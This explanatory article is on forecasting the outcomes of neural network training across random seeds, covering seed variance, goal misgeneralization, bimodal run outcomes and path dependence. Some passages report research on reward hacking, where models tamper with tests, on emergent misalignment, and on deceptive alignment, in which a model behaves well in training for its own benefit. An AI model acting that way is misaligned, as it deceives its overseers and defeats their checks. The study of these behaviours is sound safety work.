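# Forecasting the distribution of training outcomes and forecasting a single training run

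## Recipes, seeds and the two forecasts

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with random weights and run a training procedure that adjusts them until the network does well on a body of examples. Chance enters this procedure in several places, so running it twice produces two different networks. The difference often hardly matters, but sometimes it affects the behaviour people care about most, such as which goal a game-playing program pursues in a level unlike any it trained on. Forecasting the outcome of training therefore involves two predictions: how often the procedure produces each kind of network, and which kind the next run will produce.

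### What a training run does

The standard training procedure is gradient descent. The network processes a small batch of examples, and a formula called the loss turns its errors into a single number, where lower is better. The algorithm uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. It moves each weight a small step in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small language models for 143,000 such steps.

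An image network may learn to detect edges in its early layers and faces in its later ones through repeated adjustments to its weights, without anyone programming in what to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, gives this example. It also reports that the first and longest stage of training a large general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At that price, a company will rarely repeat a run just to see what else might have come out, which is a good reason to want a forecast.

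The training recipe is everything the developer settles before training starts: the architecture (how the network's layers connect), the data, the objective, the optimiser (the exact rule that turns gradients into steps) and hyperparameters such as the step size. The random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that expands one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. A run is one execution of a recipe with one seed, and it produces one trained model. All the runs a recipe could produce across seeds form its ensemble. (Elsewhere in machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models whose answers are averaged.) Van der Wal and colleagues trained models of five sizes with ten seeds each, which makes five recipes and fifty runs, with ten members from each recipe's very large ensemble.

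### Where the randomness comes from

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the random parts of a run. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Many recipes also alter the examples at random, for instance by flipping pictures left to right, and many include dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Seeds control all of these. Some projects, as in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), use separate seeds for the weights and the data order, and the pair can then count as a single seed. The same split between recipe and seed holds when a developer adapts an existing model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed set the data order and the starting values of a small add-on to the model, while the text, settings and number of steps stayed the same.

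Hardware adds randomness that no seed controls. Computers round the numbers they store, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each operation among thousands of parallel threads, which can finish in a different order each time. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the order also depends on the type of chip, and two types can produce models with similar overall accuracy but very different individual predictions.

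Any disturbance to the weights, even an error that small, leads the run to a different final model. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, kept everything else the same, and found about as much variation among the final models as from any other source of randomness.

Engineers can suppress the hardware's contribution, but doing so can slow computation. In one GPU library that Summers and Dinneen tested, forcing repeatable arithmetic slowed the operations by about 15%. In the experiments in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), removing the randomness from the algorithm gave models that agreed on every prediction when trained on an ordinary processor, but on a GPU the weights drifted apart within 100 steps even with everything else the same. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of the company's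 chips, treats "same seed, same trajectory" as a less demanding goal than agreement down to the last bit. Large runs can meet the stricter goal too. Google's *Stanford's Marin foundation model* reports that the training of Marin-8B, an open language model, stayed bit-for-bit reproducible through interruptions and moves between machines. Bugs and hardware glitches can also silently corrupt a run that lasts weeks, as Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *OpGuard*.

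### Why equal loss does not mean equal behaviour

Forecasting which model a run will produce is necessary only if different runs can produce models that behave differently. The loss does not rule this out, because it measures performance on the training examples. The usual check on fresh examples from the same source adds little information about out-of-distribution behaviour, meaning what a model does on inputs unlike its training data.

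*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of a program (an "agent") that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two agents go to different places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, can both do well on the training data and differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others) and on random effects such as the initial weights.

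Strong biases send every run to the same solution, so if that solution is bad, every run is bad. Where the biases leave several solutions open, the seed decides which one a run reaches. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with equally good results on held-out data. They contrast the resulting failures with structural ones, in which the training data favour the wrong solution and identically trained models should share the same defect. Their case studies, in fields from medical imaging to language processing, include models that differed only in their seed and relied on different shortcuts.

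Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, trace such differences to the internal algorithms the networks have learned. This is hard to dispute, since two networks that compute the same thing on every input cannot behave differently. They also make the larger argument that aligning AI requires a theory of how data shape those algorithms, and they defend it against the view that such a theory is unnecessary or out of reach.

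Alignment researchers worry most about differences in goals. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, which is whether the training objective matches what the developers want, from inner alignment, which is whether the goal the model acquires matches that objective. Their strict definition of inner alignment covers only models that search for actions scoring well by some internal standard. Shah and colleagues use a behavioural test that applies to more systems. They say a model's goal has misgeneralised if, in a new setting, the model still has the skills to do what its designers intended but its behaviour fits some other goal. Loosely, inner alignment is whether the learned goal is the intended one.

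An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is entirely correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ran skilfully past it to the right-hand end. The training reward could not have revealed this problem, because running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward on the training levels.

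### The two forecasts in symbols

Let R be a recipe and s a seed, and let T(R, s) be the trained model that comes out. Let g be a map that assigns each trained model to an outcome class, a category defined by some property the forecaster cares about. With two classes, g might sort models into "has the intended goal" and "misaligned". The share of seeds that lead to class c is

p(c) = (number of seeds s for which g(T(R, s)) = c) / (number of seeds).

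A distribution forecast predicts p(c) for each class and is about the recipe. A single-run forecast predicts g(T(R, s)) for one run and is about the model that run produces.

The map g takes some work to define. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes, then recorded which of two new objects each agent went to first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as full preference. That figure is a rate across one agent's test mazes, whereas the share p is a rate across agents. A recipe in which every agent picks the gem 80% of the time differs from one in which 80% of agents always pick it.

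One finished run settles a single-run forecast but is only weak evidence about a distribution forecast. A recipe that goes wrong in 5% of runs produces a well-behaved model 95% of the time, but a recipe that goes wrong in half of its runs still produces one 50% of the time, so one good run does little to distinguish them. Ten good runs in a row do distinguish them, since the first recipe would give that result about 60% of the time and the second about once in a thousand.

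T(R, s) is deterministic. When the recipe, the seed and the behaviour of the hardware are all fixed, training produces the same model each time, as the runs on ordinary processors showed. (Where the hardware's noise stays on, s can stand for the seed together with the order in which the chips did their sums, and p becomes a share of those combinations.) So p is a proportion in a population of runs, and it becomes a probability only because of what the forecaster does not know. Someone who knows the seed has, in principle, all the information needed to determine the outcome, but usually can't predict it any better, because getting from the seed to the outcome may require carrying out the whole run. Processes that allow no quicker route are called computationally irreducible.

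### Three recipes compared

Suppose a forecaster knows p, the share of misaligned runs, but has no useful information about the next seed. If nobody chose that seed for its result, every seed is equally likely as far as the forecaster knows, so the best probability for the next run being misaligned is p.

The Brier score makes this exact. It is the squared difference between the probability someone announced and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not, so lower is better. A forecaster who announces q for a recipe with share p can expect a score of

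p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero when q = p. The other term does not depend on the forecast, and only knowledge about the particular run can reduce it.

Entropy measures the same remainder in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For two classes, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). On average, no clue about an individual run can give more information about its class than the entropy, and a perfect single-run forecast gives exactly that much.

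| Share of misaligned runs, p | Brier score of forecasting p | Most that single-run knowledge can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | about 0.29 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit |

The recipe with no misaligned runs has zero entropy. Its distribution already gives the result of every run, so a single-run forecast adds nothing. The same is true of a recipe whose runs are all misaligned, even though it is the worst possible recipe. Entropy measures how mixed the outcomes are, not how good they are.

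When the share of misaligned runs is 0.05, knowing that share provides roughly four fifths of the possible improvement in expected Brier score. A forecaster who knows nothing and predicts 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25. Knowing the share lowers this to 0.0475, and knowing the run's outcome lowers it to zero. The 0.29 bits are an average over runs. Learning that a run is good gives about 0.07 bits of information, while learning that it is misaligned gives about 4.3, so misaligned runs account for about three quarters of the average.

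When the share is 0.5, by contrast, knowing it gives no better score on the next run than knowing nothing, so any useful information about that run has to come from the run itself. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a forum post on how far the course of training decides its result, gives the example of an agent that ends up with the wrong goal in half of its training runs. The post separates the question of how much runs vary from the question of whether examining the half-trained model could show which result the run will produce.

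The two forecasts therefore differ only when a recipe's outcomes vary across seeds, which is true of some real recipes but not others. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds, so for CoinRun a good forecast of the distribution would have been very nearly a forecast of each run. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found mixed outcomes in 100 agents that differed only in seed and had learned to find a yellow line on a black background. Yellow on a screen is red light plus green light, so an agent can learn this task through either colour channel. When offered a red line and a green one, the agents that showed a preference divided about evenly.

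How mixed a recipe looks also depends on g. Sorting those 100 agents by whether they learned the task they trained on puts nearly all of them in one class, so the two forecasts nearly coincide. Sorting them by colour splits them roughly evenly. If g gave every distinct set of weights its own class, nearly every run would be in a class of its own, and the distribution forecast would be almost no help in predicting the next run.

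## How much trained models differ from seed to seed

Researchers have trained networks with the same recipe hundreds of times, and in one case tens of thousands of times, to see how much the results vary. Overall accuracy on ordinary test examples usually changes very little from one seed to the next, but some runs can apply a particular rule almost perfectly while others don't apply it at all. Much of this difference in variability depends on whether a network's errors on separate test questions have separate causes or one common cause.

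### Test accuracy barely changes

For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan trained small image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories, and tested each one on the same 10,000 new images. In the main experiment, Jordan ran four versions of a recipe 60,000 times each, changing only the length of training between versions. In a smaller experiment, Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

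In the longest version, each network trained for 64 epochs, or passes through the training images. On average, the networks classified 94.42% of the test images correctly. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst of the 60,000 runs were 1.4 points apart.

Some seeds therefore look better than others. To test whether they produce better networks, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other half. A developer who reran this recipe many times and kept the top scorer would gain almost nothing, because its high score would mostly reflect luck on those particular images.

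Jordan's explanation starts from the individual images. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and let n be the number of test images. Suppose that errors are independent, meaning that a run's error on one image makes its errors on other images neither more nor less likely. Each image then works like a biased coin that every run flips. The variance of one flip (the square of its standard deviation) is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variances of independent flips add up, and averaging over n images divides the total by n²:

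variance of the test error = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / n².

For the 64-epoch recipe, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Jordan also tested the independence assumption on pairs of test images. In one pair, 36.2% of the networks got the first image right and 60.7% got the second right. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the nearly 50 million pairs, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

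Jordan used the gap between the predicted and observed variance to estimate how much the networks differ in real quality, meaning their accuracy on unlimited images like those in the test set. Multiplying the gap by n/(n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in real quality. The resulting standard deviation was only 0.033 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.034 for ImageNet. Networks trained for just 4 epochs differed more, with an estimated standard deviation in real quality of 0.52 points. Their observed accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 that independent errors would have produced.

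For tasks with two categories, a forecaster who knows the average error rate can estimate how much test error will vary between runs without repeating the training. Jordan proved that the variance of the test error is roughly the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples, if two conditions hold. The runs must be collectively calibrated, so that among images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats, and real differences in quality between runs must be small. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-way tasks, each of which divided the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups, and it accounted for 99.6% of the variation in spread between tasks.

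Two runs with different seeds, each trained for 128 epochs, still classified about 5% of the test images differently. A forecaster could predict a new network's overall accuracy very well from the average, but would do only a little better than guessing at whether that network would get the second image of the pair right.

### Independent errors cancel and shared causes do not

Suppose every network trained with a recipe gets the same 9,000 of 10,000 test images right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. Average accuracy is then 95%. If the outcomes on those 1,000 images are independent, the variance of accuracy is 1,000 × 0.25 / 10,000², and the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points. Nearly every run scores between 94.5% and 95.5%.

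Now suppose that all 1,000 images depend on one thing, such as whether the network has learned to recognise animals seen from behind. Half of the runs learn it and get all 1,000 right, while the other half get them all wrong. Each image is still classified correctly in half of the runs and the average accuracy is still 95%, but each run now scores either 90% or 100%. The standard deviation is 5 points, about 32 times what it would be if the images varied independently.

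The independent-errors formula misses this because it leaves out the covariance between the errors on each pair of images, which measures how much the two errors tend to occur together. The example has 1,000 images but 999,000 ordered pairs, so even weak correlations matter. A correlation of 0.01 between the errors on every pair would raise the standard deviation from 0.16 points to 0.52.

The average disagreement between two networks is the same whether the flips are independent or share one cause. If they are independent, any two networks disagree on about 500 images. If they share one cause, two networks disagree on all 1,000 images half of the time and on none the other half, which also averages 500. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at how scores are distributed over many runs, or at whether errors on related questions occur together.

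Jordan's ImageNet results show signs of shared causes. The 1,000 networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they differed more on images unlike the training data. On a set of sketches, the standard deviation in real accuracy was 0.257 points, about eight times that on the standard test. With that much variation, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a point on average. Jordan writes that the reason is unknown. One plausible explanation is that the training photographs don't determine how a network should classify drawings, so each run learns its own approach, which affects many sketches at once. Consistent with this, scores on the sketches were somewhat correlated with scores on another set containing many sketch-like images, whereas most other pairs of image sets showed almost no correlation.

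Ordinary accuracy can also vary when training is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned (further trained) two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The estimated standard deviation in real accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose test accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs.

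### One hundred BERTs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same BERT model 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On new examples from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on about 93% of answers.

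The researchers then tested whether the models relied on a shortcut. In the training data, a sentence often follows from another when it reuses the same words, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19% with a standard deviation of 17 points.

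Independent errors cannot produce a spread that large. Even if the category had only 100 questions, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most about 4 points. The questions all test whether a model tracks who did what to whom, so a model's answers to them are correlated.

Models trained from different seeds can also behave alike outside the training distribution. The same test included passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers. All 100 models scored between 0% and 4% on these. This matches the distinction that D'Amour and colleagues draw between failures that depend on the seed and failures built into the recipe. A forecaster who had seen a few of these models could have predicted that the next one would fail on passives, but not how it would score on swapped subjects and objects.

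McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many possible end points that fit the training data equally well, so small accidents decide which one a run reaches. Later work supports a version of this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 BERTs. The models lay in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings where the loss is low. Sorting the models by basin gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by whether they handled word order fairly well or relied on shared words.

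### Two clusters of runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied the whole distribution of outcomes at many model sizes. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds long numbers, writing the digits in reverse order with hints that mark their positions. At each model size, they used 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

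The runs differed in length generalisation, the ability to handle problems longer than any in training. Zhao and colleagues trained the counting models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on 60, and trained the addition models on lengths of up to 35 and tested them on 40. At many sizes the distribution of runs was bimodal, with one cluster that mostly solved the longer problems, another that mostly failed, and little in between.

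The smallest models showed no such split, because they all failed. In the counting task, every single-layer network failed on the longer sequences, whatever its width, although all of them were nearly perfect on sequences of the training length. The second cluster appeared suddenly as the models grew. In the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Attention heads are the units that let a transformer relate parts of its input to each other. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the skill. Beyond it, the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually with size.

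The most common score, by contrast, stayed low over several sizes and then jumped at a size well above the minimum capacity, because successful runs had become more common than failed ones. A researcher who trained one model at each size would probably conclude that the skill requires a much larger network than it does.

In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as Zhao and colleagues widened the networks at a fixed depth. Average accuracy among successful runs, which they defined for this task as runs above 50% accuracy, improved steadily. The dip came entirely from a temporary drop in the share of successful runs.

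Counting an answer as correct only when every digit is right could create false clusters, since a small improvement can turn many almost-right answers into right ones. Critics have made the same argument about sudden jumps in language models' abilities. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a score that changes smoothly, the loss on the worst-predicted token (a word or piece of one) in each answer. The clusters remained, most clearly in the addition task.

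### How a gradual change looks like a sudden jump

Smooth changes in the share of successful runs can look abrupt. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failing one 5%, and that the share of successes grows steadily over five model sizes.

| Model size | Share of successful runs | Average score over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% |
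| 5 | 90% | 81.5% |

The average climbs by 17 points at each step. Yet if someone trains a single model at each size, every score on the chart is either 5% or 90%. About 57% of the time, the chart will show one clean jump from failure to success, although the size at which it happens depends on luck. About 41% of the time, at least one larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Someone who sees one clean jump would naturally think that the models had crossed a threshold, and would expect a second series of runs to jump at the same size.

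Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of chart in their data by following single seeds across model sizes in the counting task and picking out the seeds with the most abrupt and the smoothest rise. Both series used the same recipes. Sharing a seed number does not make models of different sizes alike, because the same random numbers fill different weights.

In this example, a forecaster with enough runs at the first three sizes could make a good guess about the distribution at the fourth. Below the minimum capacity, though, the share of successes stays at zero until the second cluster appears. Zhao and colleagues could not have predicted from two hundred failures at a small size where the first successes would come.

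### Clusters in larger language models

Fully training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole network further on a mix of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. For the version with half a billion weights, they did this 80 times for each proportion of exam questions in the mix.

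When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most of the 80 models scored close to 0%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so these models had not learned to answer in the required form. At a 10% share, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above a 20% share, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. Few runs recovered much of the original model's knowledge, so the clusters mainly separate models that learned the format from models that did not.

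The researchers checked the split at 10% by applying Hartigan's dip test to the loss on the exam questions, which changes smoothly. The test measures the gap between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. They found p < 0.001, meaning that a gap that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand samples if the true distribution had a single peak. The loss on the general training text had one smooth peak across the same 80 runs, so a developer who watched only that loss would have seen no sign that the models fell into two groups.

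Replacing the top layers is only a stand-in for full retraining. All 80 runs inherited the same lower layers, which already contained what Qwen2.5 had learned in its original training. Complete runs with different seeds might differ more, as McCoy and colleagues suspected in the case of BERT. The experiment might also exaggerate the variation, since it damages a skill and then gives the model only a little text from which to relearn it. The results show that runs of a model of this kind can split into clusters when relearning a skill, but they don't show that full training runs do.

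Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on artificial English sentences, using 80 seeds for each setting. The models had to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler but wrong rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The question examples in training fitted both rules, while other sentences in the training data favored one rule or the other.

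At one mixture of training sentences, models with three layers all scored around 70% on test sentences that distinguish the rules, because they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The extra layers made each model more consistent, but the models differed more from one another. With Qwen2.5 and 10% exam questions, by contrast, a version with 1.5 billion weights scored at or above the guessing level in every run, whereas the smaller version's runs had split. (The paper gives 80 seeds for the larger version in its main text and 20 in its appendix.) Larger models may therefore be easier or harder to forecast one run at a time, depending on the skill.

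The fifty language models of van der Wal and colleagues seem to vary much less from seed to seed. The ten seeds at each size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tasks and passed through similar stages of learning at similar times. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size of 410 million weights. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy fell, and their weights had been changing in an unusual way well before the accuracy dropped.

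These two runs broke down rather than learning a different rule. The other models also differed in their answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree on everything. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. As the coin-flip example showed, we can't tell from agreement alone whether the differences are scattered or come from a shared cause, and ten seeds per size are too few to show small clusters. The largest language models in the repeated-seed collections they list are ten models with 7 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading systems.

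### Misaligned behaviour, seed by seed

Only a handful of experiments report separate results for each seed on the behaviours that worry alignment researchers. One such behaviour is reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by exploiting the way its work is scored. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to solve programming problems by rewarding it for passing tests. The model could pass by fixing its code or by tampering with the tests. Strong penalties based on a cheating detector cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%.

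Those percentages are shares of solutions, whereas a distribution forecast is about shares of runs. A share estimated from only a few runs is also imprecise. If seven out of ten runs produced a model that usually cheats, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of such runs would extend from about 35% to 93%.

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the percentage of misaligned answers for each of three seeds. The original model gave no misaligned answers. One fine-tuning dataset consisted of insecure code, and the paper labels a comparison dataset "educational".

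| Fine-tuning data and training step | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, step 180 | 4.25% | 1.75% | 2.75% |
| Insecure code, step 375 | 5.25% | 4.25% | 2.25% |
| Educational, step 180 | 6.25% | 7.25% | 4.50% |
| Educational, step 375 | 6.00% | 8.00% | 7.75% |

The rates for insecure code vary by a factor of more than two between seeds, but the confidence intervals for the individual models are wide. For seed 0 at step 180, the interval runs from 0.25% to 11.75%, which contains all six insecure-code rates. The differences between seeds could therefore come largely from the limited set of questions. At both steps, every educational model had a higher rate than every insecure-code model. If the two kinds of data had the same effect, all three educational runs would rank above all three insecure-code runs one time in twenty, so this is moderate evidence that the recipes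 differ. It is almost no evidence about whether either recipe has a second cluster.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on one narrow dataset with different learning schedules, looking for solutions that fit the data just as well but were better behaved in general. They found no convincing example. They also found that the model's internal activity on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Both results suggest that the original model and the data determine much of the outcome. However, each learning schedule is a different recipe, so the search does not show what would happen across hundreds of seeds of one recipe.

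Larger run counts can also be misleading. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests methods that train a model to agree with itself, using models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Each combination of method and behaviour has about 25 runs. One method reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6, and about a fifth of the runs got worse. But the 25 runs consist of five seeds for each of five base models, so the standard deviation combines differences between models with differences between seeds.

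Many papers report less than this. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) uses three seeds for each experiment and gives the average, a common practice. An average of 20% misaligned answers could come from three models at 20% each, or from two at 0% and one at 60%, and a developer would want to treat these cases very differently. Claims about what training changes inside a model have the same problem. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a study in which the internal feature that changed most in one analysis ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds. The paper adds that, as far as its authors know, no recent study of how reinforcement learning alters a model's internals compares the changes with ordinary variation between runs.

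These papers study how misalignment varies across seeds in language models using three or five runs per recipe, while the experiments on addition and counting use 200 or more. The 100 maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek are an exception, but they are tiny networks that choose between coloured lines. Three runs are enough to show that a behaviour can occur, but they are a poor guide to its distribution. A recipe that splits evenly between two outcomes will give the same outcome in all three runs one time in four. If 5% of a recipe's runs end in a dangerous class, three runs will miss that class 86% of the time.

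## Which runs are counted, and what an early checkpoint adds

The share of misaligned models can depend on which runs are counted. The formula for p(c) covers every seed of one fixed recipe. A forecaster could also count runs whose settings differ slightly, or every version of a recipe that different laboratories might write. Someone who has a run's initial weights, or a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), can count only the runs that could continue from there. As that set shrinks, the distribution forecast turns into a single-run forecast.

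### Seeds, settings and laboratories

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5, the seed made little difference to whether a model learned the answer format when exam questions made up 5% or more than 20% of the training text. A forecaster who pools runs at every proportion from 5% to 20% will find widely varying outcomes, with much of the variation due to the proportion.

Pooling recipes like this requires weights. Let w(R) be the weight on recipe R, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let p(R) be the share of R's seeds that end in the class of interest. The pooled share P is the sum of w(R)p(R) over the recipes. The part of the Brier score that remains when someone forecasts P for a single run from the pool is P(1 − P), and it splits into two terms:

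P(1 − P) = average of p(R)(1 − p(R)) + variance of p(R) between recipes.

The average measures the uncertainty that comes from seeds, and the variance measures the uncertainty that comes from differences between recipes. Suppose ten laboratories each train their own version of a recipe, and half of all possible runs across the ten end in a misaligned model. This could happen in either of two ways. If every version goes wrong on half of its seeds, the uncertainty comes entirely from seeds, and a laboratory that gets a misaligned model has an even chance of a good one if it tries again. If five versions always go wrong and the other five never do, a new seed doesn't change the outcome, and each laboratory can learn from one run which kind of version it has.

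Forecasters who agree on how every run would turn out can still give different probabilities if they weight the runs differently. Suppose the step size may lie anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01, and every run with a step size above 0.001 goes wrong. If the forecaster spreads the weight evenly over that range, about 91% of the runs go wrong. If the weight is spread evenly over the logarithm of the step size, as engineers often do when they search for good settings, 50% go wrong. Seeds don't cause this problem, because developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another. The problem is serious when the forecaster counts every laboratory's versions of the run, because only a few laboratories train the largest models, they borrow from one another, and nobody has a list of the recipes they might have written.

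### Two pictures of training

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, the 2022 post with the example of an agent that ends up with the wrong goal half the time, defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. It describes two extreme pictures and mostly leaves open which is closer to the truth.

With maximum path dependence, the circuits that a network learns early shape everything it learns later. (A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out one part of the computation.) These early circuits differ between runs and persist through training. A model's general character midway through training is therefore a good guide to its final character, even if the model becomes much more capable in between. To judge which of two final models is more likely, one has to reason through the order in which the network learns things.

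With minimum path dependence, the order in which a network learns things doesn't matter, and similar training setups all lead to the same result. Networks often replace clumsy early circuits with better ones, so a model's general character can change late in training.

In one of the post's diagrams, a network may learn feature A or feature B first. A makes C easier to learn, B makes D easier, and C and D exclude each other. Suppose that C goes with corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, while D goes with deceptive alignment, in which a model with other goals behaves well in training because it expects to benefit. A developer who finds C or D near the end of training can then predict which kind of model will come out. In another diagram, the run forks in the same way, but a component E arises late and destroys both C and D. A safety property that depended on C would look stable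 until just before it disappeared.

High path dependence makes it worthwhile to test a model halfway through training, when it is simpler and perhaps easier to examine, and to correct it then. But it also requires laboratories to copy a training procedure very exactly to get the same result. The post suggests that alignment is probably more sensitive to changes in the procedure than capabilities are, so a laboratory could reproduce a model's skills without reproducing its goals. Low path dependence largely removes this problem, but it makes an early check less reliable.

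The post breaks path dependence into eight properties, which its authors lumped together on an unproven guess that they go together. Four of them bear directly on forecasting:

- Variance across runs is how much the final models differ when only the seed changes. For alignment, the important differences would be in goals or deceptiveness.
- Sensitivity to the setup is how much the models differ when the recipe changes slightly, as when two laboratories train language models with the same broad approach and different details. This decides whether one laboratory's good result is evidence about another's.
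- Distinct clusters exist if, for example, models answer five related questions with all "yes" or all "no" and never with a mixture. Bimodal outcomes like those in the counting and addition experiments are clusters of this kind. If the clusters are also stable, a small correction in mid-training fades away, while a large enough one moves the model to the other cluster for good.
- Predictive power of the mid-training model is whether pausing a run and inspecting the model shows how it will turn out. Early safety tests depend on it.

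The post ends by reducing all this to how well the middle of a run predicts its end and how well one run predicts another. Putting everything on a single scale from low to high path dependence assumes that when one kind of prediction works well, the other works badly. This assumption isn't logically necessary, and the post leaves open whether it is true.

| | The halfway model predicts the final model | The halfway model does not |
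|---|---|---|
| Runs end alike | Every run settles early on the same result | A late change brings every run to the same result |
| Runs end differently | Runs part early and stay apart | Chance late in training decides |

The lower left cell is the high-path-dependence picture, and the upper right is the low-path-dependence one. When runs end alike, a distribution forecast already predicts each run, so a checkpoint can add nothing. If runs diverge early, the forecaster can predict only the share of runs that will reach each outcome at first, but can forecast a single run well by the middle of training. The lower right cell is the worst for anyone responsible for one particular model, because no early test will help.

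### Fifty bits

Two commenters on the post argued about whether existing evidence had already settled the matter. One would have bet strongly on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because replicability already provides a great deal of evidence. The commenter's reasoning was that if people keep training the same kind of network and getting the same kind of result, the details can't matter much.

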